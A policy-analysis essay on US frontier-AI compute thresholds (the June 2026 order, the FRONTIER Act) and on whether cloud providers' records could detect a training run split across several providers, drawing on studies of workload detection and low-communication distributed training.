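The Trump administration chose to judge models by what they can do. The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains no compute figure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask for that decision while the model is still under development, and then choose whether to offer the government 30 days of early access.

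Even this voluntary scheme met opposition. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing of a nearly identical draft in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it. That draft allowed up to 90 days of access.

Officials finalised the framework by the beginning of August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had not published it by September. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose that a review took place or release its results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. However, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

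A capability test answers Hooker's objection, at least for cyberattacks, because it directly measures the ability that worries officials, whatever mix of training, distillation and long reasoning produced it. A model made with 3×10^24 FLOP could qualify as easily as one made with a hundred times more. But the test can only be run once a model exists, so it cannot give the six months' notice that the Commerce Department wanted in 2024. National Law Review points out that the benchmarks are classified, so a developer also cannot work out for itself whether it is covered.

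In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a compromise based on export rules. Those rules include simple public figures, such as processor speed, so that companies know when they need a licence, while the government keeps its assessment methods secret. She suggests that officials could likewise keep their cyber tests classified and publish a compute or capability screen so that developers know whether to expect a review. She also doubts that the process is as voluntary as it looks, because in the two months after the order, Anthropic's frontier models were shut down for nineteen days under an export-control order.

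### What the FRONTIER Act keeps

The main bill in Congress on catastrophic AI risk, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (H.R. 9925), relies heavily on company size but applies a compute threshold first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting operations used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modifications. A company that has never trained or begun to train such a model is not a frontier developer, regardless of its wealth.

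The bill then sets heavier or lighter duties according to revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, counted for a developer and its affiliates together. The duties in the table come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
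|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum | transparency report when it deploys a new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | published safety framework, annual independent audit, registration with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

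The spending test replaced an earlier test based on revenue. The discussion draft of June 2026 had set the line for large developers at $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office that tying coverage to research and development investment would spare smaller innovators. A spending test also covers companies that spend heavily long before they earn much, which a high revenue threshold would miss.

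The bill's definition works much like California's, so the four providers' shares of the run count together. The bill omits California's explicit reference to developers that intend to pass the threshold, but "initiated the training" probably covers a developer that plans a run of this size from the start. It also leaves open the question about subsidiaries that SB 53 raises. It adds up spending and revenue across affiliates, but only for an entity that is already a frontier developer, and it does not add up affiliates' compute. The sponsors' summary does not list any duty to report a compute total.

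One clause would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them, which conflicts with the critics' main complaint. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithms and hardware. But if better methods allowed a model trained with 10^25 FLOP to do what today takes 10^26, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover that model.

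The bill's prospects are unclear. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two co-sponsors from each party, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might combine the bill with others for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

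Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, and it would let stricter state laws stand. The original would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The full text of the revision was not yet public on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). None of the reported changes concerns the 10^26 figure. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Trahan will have to introduce it again to pursue it.

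### The reply: a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of the critics' facts. Pistillo and Villalobos call thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and value them as a way to select models for closer attention, such as capability tests. The main advantage of a threshold over such tests is that it can be applied earlier. The developer in the example knows its planned total when it signs its four contracts, but the finished model, which testers would most want to examine, does not exist until the hundredth day of training. Adding up the compute also takes very little work, whereas a good test of hacking ability requires skilled people and access to the model.

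Compute thresholds and tests suit different stages, and a government can use both. The AI Act already does so to some extent, because the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on other grounds. In the United States, state laws filter models by compute but don't follow up with tests, while the June order provides for tests without a public filter for choosing which models to test.

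How much a compute threshold's mistakes matter depends on the duty it triggers. If a threshold wrongly includes a harmless model, a duty to report takes up some of the developer's staff time. The same mistake would be far more harmful if it led to a licence requirement or an order to stop training. Ball's Hyperdimensional essay makes nearly the same distinction. He thought compute thresholds were fine for getting a few leading companies to talk to the government about their plans, and objected to them mainly as a basis for anything lasting or burdensome. He and the defenders of compute thresholds disagree less than they appear to about who should file a report.

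The critics have a stronger argument about capable models that a compute threshold misses. Changing the number would not fix this, because distillation and long reasoning can put a capable model below any threshold that still exempts universities and small firms. Even so, Governor Newsom's experience suggests that compute is hard to replace. In his 2024 veto message on SB 1047, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on an evaluation of a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

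### Other triggers and the divided run

If lawmakers accepted this criticism and dropped compute entirely, splitting a run would make no difference for a developer that the government already knows. Four invoices of about $104 million each, at $2 a chip-hour, would add up to the same $418 million in the developer's accounts as a single invoice. The NSA would test the same finished model whichever companies had hosted the training. Developers would have no reason to split runs to avoid reporting, because renting from more suppliers does not get anyone under a revenue or capability test.

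A cloud provider would be a less useful source of information under a trigger not based on compute, because it can at least make a rough estimate of the compute it supplied. The table shows what one of the four providers could learn about the example run under each kind of trigger.

| Trigger | When the developer can know the answer | What one provider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | before training | chip-hours, and from them a rough figure for its own quarter |
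| Development spending | as it signs contracts and pays bills | its own invoices, about $104 million |
| Revenue | after it begins to sell | whatever the customer publishes |
| Tested capability | once there is a model to test | nothing |

A spending test applied by providers would have the same problem as a FLOP test, because each provider knows exactly what it charged but cannot see the other three bills, and changing prices would complicate it further. The FRONTIER Act also counts only spending on development, which includes training, security and evaluation. Money that a customer spends on answering its users' questions would presumably not count, and a provider cannot easily tell that spending from development spending on a bill.

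This matters most for an unknown developer. Suppose a well-funded start-up with no revenue trains the example model across four providers as its first large project. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to register, and its transparency report would be due only when it deployed the model. The Kill Switch Act would not apply to it until the model had earned $500 million. The June order would depend on the start-up coming forward. Before release, the four providers that had each rented it 21,750 chips would be best placed to notice it, but none of these measures would require them to tell anyone.

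## Whether providers' records would reveal a divided run

Even if a law required the four providers to tell the government about such a start-up, they could report only what they know. The first disagreement about who should report is over a factual question, whether providers' records would reveal a divided run. Supporters of provider reporting think that ordinary business records would do so once someone combined them. If they are wrong, the duty would burden providers and customers and still miss a developer that stays silent.

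### What a provider records

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small firms. They group the information a provider can have about a customer into five categories.

| Kind of information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | yes | much of it |
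| Billing records | type and number of chips, hours rented | yes | hardly, if at all |
| Readings from the cluster | power draw, traffic between machines | yes | partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Readings from each machine | how busy the chips and their memory are | some do | partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | code, data, training settings | no | not applicable |

Billing records are the most reliable of these records because the provider itself assigns the machines and counts the hours. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it, so they know how much a customer sent, when, and to what outside address. They keep the cluster readings mainly to find faults and run the service efficiently.

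A provider is less certain to see what happens inside a rented machine. Counting the operations a chip has performed may take a special tool from the chipmaker or privileged access to the machine's software. A provider without either can use power draw and network traffic instead, but power draw does not rise in proportion to the work done, so it gives only a rough estimate.

The last row matters most for a divided run. Under their usual terms, providers look at a customer's code or data only to keep the cluster running or when the law requires it. A provider therefore does not know which model its customer is training, or whether the job began from a checkpoint made elsewhere. None of the five kinds includes the customer's other suppliers.

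### Why a large contract does not give a training total

Billing records give only an upper limit on a customer's training compute. Heim and colleagues call this limit the "compute budget".

Suppose a developer rents 60,000 H100s from one provider for a year and uses them for everything it does. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform about 7.6×10^26 FLOP. Training one model with 5 per cent of that would take 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold of 10^26, while using half would take 3.8×10^26, which is above it. The model would cross the threshold if it used more than about 13 per cent of the total, but the billing records don't show how much of the compute went into any one model.

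A provider that measures how busy its chips were, instead of assuming a share of peak speed, can estimate total operations more accurately. It still cannot assign those operations to a particular model without identifying which jobs were training, a task called workload classification, and then working out which training jobs belonged together.

### How Seferis and Fist would find a divided run

The fullest attempt to solve this is *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), published in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence. It builds on the proposal by Heim and colleagues, to which Fist was also one of the main contributors.

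The argument rests on five assumptions. Fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model. Those providers can record the main measurements of each job without reading the customer's code or data. They can verify who their customers are. They may report large jobs, and who owns them, to one another or to a central body. Finally, a developer wants its model within about 18 months, since the field moves quickly and a typical run lasts about a hundred days.

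Seferis and Fist's last assumption is that the method succeeds if avoiding it would stretch a training run to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date. They do not try to make secret training impossible.

The method begins by sorting jobs. If the customer declares that a job is training, the provider records it as training. Otherwise the provider checks the job's total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines against set limits. A job above all three limits counts as "training", a job above one or two as "potentially training", and a job below all of them as "non-training".

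They suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, to catch the individual parts of a divided run. Heim and Egan had already urged the government to watch use below the threshold for signs of structuring, and this proposal adds a specific figure. The limit is low, since about 290 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days, at a cost of roughly $1.4 million at $2 a chip-hour.

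The sorting is deliberately crude, and Seferis and Fist give a good reason why it can be. A training job needs the same operations, speed and links whatever else the customer runs alongside it, so extra activity can only raise the measurements. They accept inspecting some innocent customers to reduce the risk of missing a guilty one.

The next step combines each customer's jobs. The method takes everything a customer is running or has booked, keeps the jobs that might be training, and checks every stretch of time between the first start and the last finish. It adds up jobs that follow one another, jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and mixtures of the two. If any combined total reaches the legal threshold, or any combined rate reaches a set speed, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

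The limit on data exchanged depends on the size of the model, because machines training one model in parallel normally share corrections to all its weights after every batch of data. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, one exchange is about two terabytes. One exchange a second for a hundred days would total about 17 million terabytes. Seferis and Fist would set the limit a few orders of magnitude below that total, to leave a margin. A thousandfold margin would put it at about 17,000 terabytes, still far more than a provider is likely to overlook.

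### The four-provider run on separate records

If the run is divided in parallel, each of the four providers records 21,750 H100s in use for a hundred days, with heavy traffic among them. Each provider's share is far above the 10^24 limit, so the provider would class it as training or potentially training, whatever the customer declared. But the share is 7.5×10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold, so a provider that checks only totals would look no further into it. If the run is divided sequentially, each provider records 87,000 chips in use for 25 days, which gives the same total.

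The limit on speed changes this result. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that training a leading model without exceeding it would take at least three or four years. If a leading model takes 10^26 FLOP to train, finishing in three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, or some 2,600 H100s at 40 per cent of peak. Each provider in the example supplies eight times that rate if they work in parallel and 33 times if they take turns, so each would put the developer on its inspection list without any information from the others.

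This looks like a strong result, and it supports the advice of Heim and colleagues to measure the rate of use as well as the total. But the limit works because it catches nearly every large customer. At $2 a chip-hour, a customer above it spends at least about $46 million a year. The method does not require proof that the customer is training anything, so it would also list a company that uses 3,000 chips only to answer users' questions.

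One provider's records can identify a large customer, which is useful when the government does not already know about it. They cannot show that the customer's run is divided among providers or how large the whole run is. To find out, the regulator would have to ask the developer, much as the Commerce Department did with its January 2024 survey, and the developer would have to answer.

A single provider's records come closer to revealing that the example run exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because each quarter of the run exceeds it alone. The provider would still have to know that the work was training and that all of it went into one model.

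### The same run on pooled records

If the four providers could legally send their records to a central body, it could match the four entries and add them up. Besides the other legal obstacles to this, *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, raises questions about unreasonable searches under the US Constitution.

| | Parallel division | Sequential division |
|---|---|---|
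| One provider's record | 21,750 H100s for 100 days | 87,000 H100s for 25 days |
| Total at one provider | 7.5×10^25 FLOP | 7.5×10^25 FLOP |
| Rate at one provider, against the three-year limit | 8 times | 33 times |
| Pooled total | 3×10^26 FLOP, if the records show enough data passing between the jobs | 3×10^26 FLOP |

Seferis and Fist suggest that providers protect customers' privacy by replacing their legal names with identifiers. For the records to be matched, a customer's identifier would have to be the same at all four providers, so they would need one rule for deciding who the customer is. If four subsidiaries of one company each signed with a different provider, and each provider based its identifier on the subsidiary, the central body would see four unrelated customers of ordinary size.

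The method can include jobs that a customer has booked but not started. If the customer planned to use the providers one after another, the body could then see the whole run before the first provider began. Reports of past use would reveal the run later. If providers reported every 30 days, the first reports would show 9×10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold, and the second would bring the total to 1.8×10^26 FLOP. The body would learn on day 60 that the run had crossed the threshold on day 34.

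In parallel division, the pooled records have to show a link between the jobs. One provider can see a steady stream of data going to an outside address. If the amounts and times match those of data arriving at another provider, that is good evidence of a single run. Seferis and Fist add that a normal training job exchanges almost nothing with the outside world, so a job that looks like training but sends out large amounts of data at regular intervals is suspicious even on one provider's records.

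The rule for successive jobs requires no such link, so it is harder to avoid but more likely to be wrong. Suppose another developer trains four separate models of 7.5×10^25 FLOP, one after another, each with a different provider. No American rule based on 10^26 operations would cover any of them, but the method adds the four jobs, gets 3×10^26 FLOP and lists the developer, just as it does with the divided run.

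The regulator could look for the checkpoint moving from one provider to the next. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights alone would fill a file of about two terabytes, far less than the traffic that parallel training normally produces. Developers presumably copy files of that size between providers whenever they start running a finished model somewhere new, so a transfer would be weak evidence of a divided run. The pooled records would give the regulator a reason to ask whether the four jobs trained one model, but the answer would have to come from the developer's own logs.

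### How much the paper establishes

Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement". They reason through each way of dividing a run and show that their rules would catch it, but they do not test the rules on real or simulated records from a cloud company. Their conclusion therefore depends on their assumptions, which vary widely in quality.

The assumption about recording is the best supported, since providers already collect most of the measurements. The assumption about the number of providers matters less than it seems, because a central body could handle reports from thirty companies as well as from ten, provided that all of them took part. The paper is too optimistic about identity checks. It treats them as already mandatory for providers, but the American proposal that would have required them never took effect.

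The fourth assumption, that providers report to each other or to a central body, is the weakest because governments and companies disagree about such reporting. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it is "only partially implemented" and that the main difficulty is political. They suggest that providers might share information voluntarily, but companies that compete for the same customers have little reason to. Without this assumption, the paper's method leaves only the speed limit that each provider applies on its own.

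The paper also assumes that false alarms would be a small burden, because only a handful of companies can afford to train a leading model. That is true of companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars, but not of everyone above a limit that can be reached with $1.4 million of computing. Most of those customers would never be inspected, but providers would still have to sort their jobs, store the results and perhaps report them. Since one measurement above its limit is enough to make a job "potentially training", the list could also fill with small customers. The paper sets the limit for links between machines at the speed of the best current hardware. If a provider checked the links a customer had rented, and not the traffic on them, almost anyone using a modern cluster would qualify.

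The paper does not estimate how many customers the rules would wrongly flag. A regulator would want that number before adopting them, and a provider could calculate it by running the rules on last year's records, without sharing anything. This test would also show whether the limits could be raised without missing the cases that matter.

Seferis and Fist name one case in which their method would fail, where developers learn to train a leading model in parts that exchange almost no data. The rule for parallel jobs would then find no link between the parts, and the problem would be worse if the parts could be small. The evidence they cite against this comes from 2024 or earlier, so it can't settle whether a frontier run could now work with so little communication. This doesn't affect runs divided into successive jobs, because the rule for those needs no traffic between jobs.

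The limits would also need regular revision. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24, the bottom of their range, in a little over four years.

### Tests of whether a provider can recognise training

The method would produce fewer false alarms if providers could reliably separate training from other work. Heim and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts, including one that used a public set of more than 3,000 jobs and identified different kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. They cautioned that researchers had mostly generated these jobs themselves, on a few types of machine, and that real customers are more varied. They also thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high, given the possible consequences of wrongly reporting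 a customer to a regulator. Seferis and Fist are less concerned about false alarms, although Fist worked on both papers.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a program to distinguish machine-learning training from other computing jobs. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The data came from 162 different jobs run on nine models of chip. The program was right 98.2 per cent of the time on jobs outside its training data. It also worked on types of chip missing from that data, which suggests that a regulator would not need a separate program for each data centre.

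Rahman and Tajdari say that Seferis and Fist's method relies on each host to classify its own jobs, and they present their own work as the foundation that method lacks. This is only partly right. The crude size limits would flag the example run even if no provider could recognise training, so good classification would mainly shorten the list of flagged jobs.

How much it would shorten the list depends on how rare training is. Working from 30-second stretches of readings, the program wrongly identified other work as training 3.06 per cent of the time. If a provider ran it on 1,000 jobs, 20 of them training, then at the same error rate it would catch almost all of the 20 and wrongly flag about 30 others, so three out of five alarms would be false. A provider that watched each job for days could presumably do much better, and one that looked only at its fifty largest customers would have one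 or two false alarms.

The difference in scale is harder to dismiss. The experiments took about 117 chip-hours in total, on machines with up to eight chips, while one provider's share of the example run takes 52 million chip-hours. Training on many chips may well be easier to recognise than training on one, as Rahman and Tajdari found at the scales they tested, because the chips have to communicate in distinctive ways. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that running a large model also spreads work across the chips in a server, so the traffic between them may not distinguish training from use.

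The other two studies deal with a provider or developer that the regulator does not trust. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) argue in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that readings from the chip can be trusted only as far as the company that controls the machine. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of its activity. A program trained on the samples separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They tested only one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to use the method in a data centre.

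*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for detecting training from power readings taken at the edge of the building. Training alternates between calculating, which draws a lot of power, and communicating, which draws less. In the paper's model, this cycle repeats about once a second, and the method looks for it in five minutes of readings. It found at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Against the most effective concealment tested, it caught at least 87 per cent of runs over a full day.

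| Study | What it reads | Main result | Scale of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | the chip's own readings | 98.2 per cent accuracy | up to 8 chips in one machine |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | a probe on the chip's power cables | 97 per cent accuracy | one chip |
| Kimpson and colleagues | power for a whole facility | at least 96 per cent detected, 1 per cent false alarms | simulated data |

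Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. In their simulation, one job takes 90 per cent of the peak power available for AI work, so its power cycle is easy to detect. A quarter of a divided run might share a building with several other customers' jobs and be much harder to pick out. Anything else with a similar cycle also sets off the detector.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a chip is really busy without relying on the chip's own readings or outside meters, by timing how it responds to set calculations and memory requests. It starts from the premise that current chips offer little information that an outsider can trust.

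For a provider that is willing to cooperate, these doubts about trust matter less, and the simplest readings might be enough. But the studies all address whether a machine is training, and a regulator looking for a divided run also needs to know whether machines at different companies are training the same model. A perfect classifier at each of the four providers would give the regulator four correct reports, each of a training job of 7.5×10^25 FLOP, but would not show that the jobs belonged to one run. If the reports were pooled, they would still be more useful than four invoices, because they would exclude customers that only run finished models and so leave the developer on a much shorter list.

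## Whether a frontier training run can be spread over several providers

The difficulty of spotting a divided run matters only if developers can divide a large run. Dean Ball left open in 2024 whether they can, and there is now a partial answer. A developer can divide almost any run sequentially, using one provider after another, with the tools it already has. Dividing a run in parallel among separate owners has worked for models trained with a few hundred times less compute than the American threshold, but nobody has publicly shown it at the frontier.

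### Sequential division: moving a saved model

In sequential division, the checkpoint that one provider passes to the next holds the weights and the state of the optimiser, the part of the training software that decides how far to adjust each weight and keeps running averages of past corrections. The checkpoint is about three times the size of the weights alone (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). For a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, that is six terabytes, which a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in 80 minutes. The four-provider run needs three such transfers, which would add four hours to a hundred days.

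Each provider also needs the training data. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. By that estimate, 3×10^26 FLOP would train a trillion-weight model on about 50 trillion tokens, or about 200 terabytes at four bytes a token. Copying the data would take nearly two days at the same speed, but the developer could do it weeks in advance.

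Large training runs routinely restart from checkpoints. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training over the internet that is unrelated to the AGORA collection of laws. A planned move to another provider also involves restarting from a checkpoint, though it takes more preparation.

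Most of the work in moving a training run between providers is preparation. A trillion-weight model does not fit on one chip, so developers split it across many, and the best way to split it depends on how fast the chips can communicate. Avraham and colleagues contrast Llama 3 405B, which Meta split in four ways at once over 16,384 H100s, with DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek left out one of the usual methods because the links inside its servers were slower. A developer that moves between two Nvidia clusters may therefore have to redesign part of its set-up. Moving from Nvidia chips to Google's or Amazon's is harder, because the developer also needs training software written for the new chip. The weights are only numbers, which any of these chips can load. Anthropic already maintains software for all three kinds of chip, so it has done much of this work.

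At $2 a chip-hour, leaving 87,000 H100s idle costs about $4.2 million a day. If the developer needed a week at each new provider to get its software running properly, the three moves would add about $88 million to a computing bill of $418 million. The developer could reduce this expense by testing on a few hundred chips beforehand.

Contracts are a further obstacle, because each provider would have to supply all 87,000 chips for only 25 days, while large contracts now commonly run for years. OpenAI or Anthropic could use the chips for other work the rest of the time, since both also serve models to the public. A smaller developer with nothing else to run might have to pay for all four clusters for the full hundred days, which would cost about $1.7 billion.

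A developer that has found 87,000 chips at one provider usually has no reason to leave after 25 days. It might move if its lease ended, the provider had promised the chips to someone else, or a newer cluster opened elsewhere. The most natural time to move is between pre-training and fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, since the later stages may suit different machines. Developers seldom disclose where each stage took place, so such moves could be fairly common without the public knowing.

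### Parallel division: exchanging updates at every step

In parallel division, each provider keeps a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of every batch of data, a method called data parallelism. At each step, every copy produces a correction for each weight. The providers have to combine these corrections before the next step, or the copies will diverge.

Machines usually combine their corrections to the model's weights by passing them around a ring. With n participants, each one sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the full set of corrections, which is 1.5 times for four participants and almost twice for a large group. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, the full set is two terabytes, so each of four providers would send three terabytes per step and receive the same amount.

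The number of steps depends on the batch size. DeepSeek trained V3 on batches of 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that size, a run on 50 trillion tokens takes about 800,000 steps, or roughly one every ten seconds over a hundred days. The table gives the traffic for ten-second steps.

| | Exchange at every step | Exchange at every hundredth step |
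|---|---|---|
| Exchanges in 100 days | 864,000 | 8,640 |
| Data each provider sends | 2.6 million terabytes | 26,000 terabytes |
| Average speed needed, each way | 2,400 gigabits per second | 24 gigabits per second |

On the 10-gigabit connection that could move a checkpoint in 80 minutes, one exchange would take 40 minutes, and the developer would need an exchange for every ten seconds of computing. At that rate, the hundred-day run would take about 66 years.

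The speeds in the table assume that the chips keep computing while the data travels. In ordinary training they wait, so the connections must be even faster. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sets a target of keeping the wait below 5 per cent of computing time, which is half a second for a ten-second step. To meet that target, each provider would need a connection of about 48,000 gigabits per second, roughly a quarter of the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

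Distance matters less than bandwidth. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher interviewed by Transformer, warned that long distances cause delays because signals in fibre travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light. But for exchanges once per step, Epoch AI calculates a delay of only 24 milliseconds over a 4,800-kilometre network. Delays would be a serious problem if providers split the model itself, with different layers or parts of layers at each site, because the sites would have to exchange data many times within a step.

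Synchronous training also runs only as fast as its slowest participant. If one of the four providers had a network fault or slower chips, the other three would wait, leaving 65,000 chips idle.

### Several sites with one owner

Large developers have overcome these limits between their own data centres. Google reported in *Gemini* (2023) that it trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model at the time, on chips it owned in multiple data centres. It split the model within each large group of chips and used data parallelism between groups. Its own network was fast enough for the groups to exchange data at every step. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach on a newer chip, using several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre. Epoch AI says the data centres were near one another.

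*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, though the distances between them are not public. OpenAI released that model before renegotiating its contract with Microsoft, so Microsoft probably operated the sites. Microsoft has since described plans for a network to train models across distant regions of its cloud. According to Transformer, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis has said that Microsoft signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to link its data centres. Nvidia has trained a model of 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, which may be the longest link in a published test of this kind.

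In all of these cases where the operator is known, one company controlled the machines. No frontier run is publicly known to have used several providers, either in parallel or in sequence. The lack of known cases is moderately good evidence that parallel division is rare, since the engineering would be novel enough for someone to publicize. It is weaker evidence that sequential division is rare, since a developer would have little reason to mention it.

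Dedicated fibre could connect different providers too. Epoch AI modelled a run of 5×10^28 FLOP spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, with ten gigawatts of power in total. The model would have 72 trillion weights, and each pair of neighbouring sites would need a link of six million gigabits per second. Epoch AI estimated that the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

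The same unit costs are less favourable for the example run. Epoch AI estimates that laying fibre costs about $53,000 a kilometre, so a 1,000-kilometre network joining four providers would cost $53 million, excluding equipment. That is about an eighth of the run's computing bill. The developer might save much of this by leasing unused "dark fibre" that already crosses the United States, which Kryś and colleagues mention as an option for the largest cloud companies.

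A bigger problem is that a customer of four competing companies, unlike Google or Microsoft, can't design both ends of a link. It would have to persuade each company to connect thousands of its machines to a rival's at these speeds. They might agree for a large enough contract, but each would rather sell the customer the whole run.

### Low-communication training

The other approach is to exchange updates less often. Google DeepMind researchers published the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), in 2023. Each site starts from the same weights and trains its own copy on different data, for perhaps a hundred steps, without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved. If θ stands for the weights at the start of the round and θ₁ to θ_M for the weights that each of M sites has reached, the average movement is

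Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] ÷ M

DiLoCo treats Δ as a correction and feeds it to a second optimiser with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds. Every site then starts the next round from the new weights. Using the second optimiser produces much better models than subtracting Δ from θ, which would give the plain average of the sites' weights.

Doubling the number of steps between exchanges halves the traffic. The original experiments went up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI. But each exchange is as large as before, which causes a burst of traffic every few minutes. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them in rotation while the chips keep computing. Compressing each number from 16 bits to 4 cuts the traffic by a further factor of four. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found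 that this barely affected quality, but at 2 bits the model's error rose by 32 per cent.

These versions still made every site wait for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, removes that wait. Ordinary processors run a central program that holds the master copy of the weights, while each site, or "learner", trains continuously. At each step, the central program collects one of 24 fragments from whichever learners are ready, merges them and sends back the result. Learners that have processed more data count for more in the merge. A learner that breaks down can copy the current state from another learner when it returns.

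Google's main purpose was to keep huge runs going when chips fail. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so that a chip failed more than twice a minute. Conventional training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure and expand again later did useful work 58 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for training split among eight separate learners. The benefit is greatest in very large runs, which gives developers a reason to make groups of chips less dependent on one another even inside one building.

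In simulations described in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), training a model of 5 billion weights across eight data centres required 198 gigabits per second with ordinary data parallelism and 0.84 with Decoupled DiLoCo. Google also used the method on a real network to train a model of 12 billion weights, with eight learners in four regions of the United States connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronous training would have been on those connections.

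Douillard points out that existing internet connections between data centres can roughly provide this speed, so no one has to build a private network. That removes the main technical reason a parallel run has had to stay with a single owner.

The method also tolerates differences between chips. In one test, half the learners used one generation of Google's TPU and half used another, and the slowest ran 18 per cent behind the fastest, with further random variation. The finished model did about as well as one trained in lockstep, a method that left the machines idle 16 per cent of the time. This is encouraging for a developer whose providers have different stocks of Nvidia chips. Mixing Nvidia's chips with Google's would be a bigger step, since the two TPU generations share a design and software.

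### What low-communication training costs in quality

Evidence on how splitting a run affects model quality is mixed, partly because the methods keep changing. For earlier versions of DiLoCo, Epoch AI estimates that a developer using eight sites instead of one would need 1.5 times the compute to get the same model. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six. On the same trend, a run split across four providers would need about 1.3 times the compute, which would raise the example run from 3×10^26 to 3.9×10^26 FLOP.

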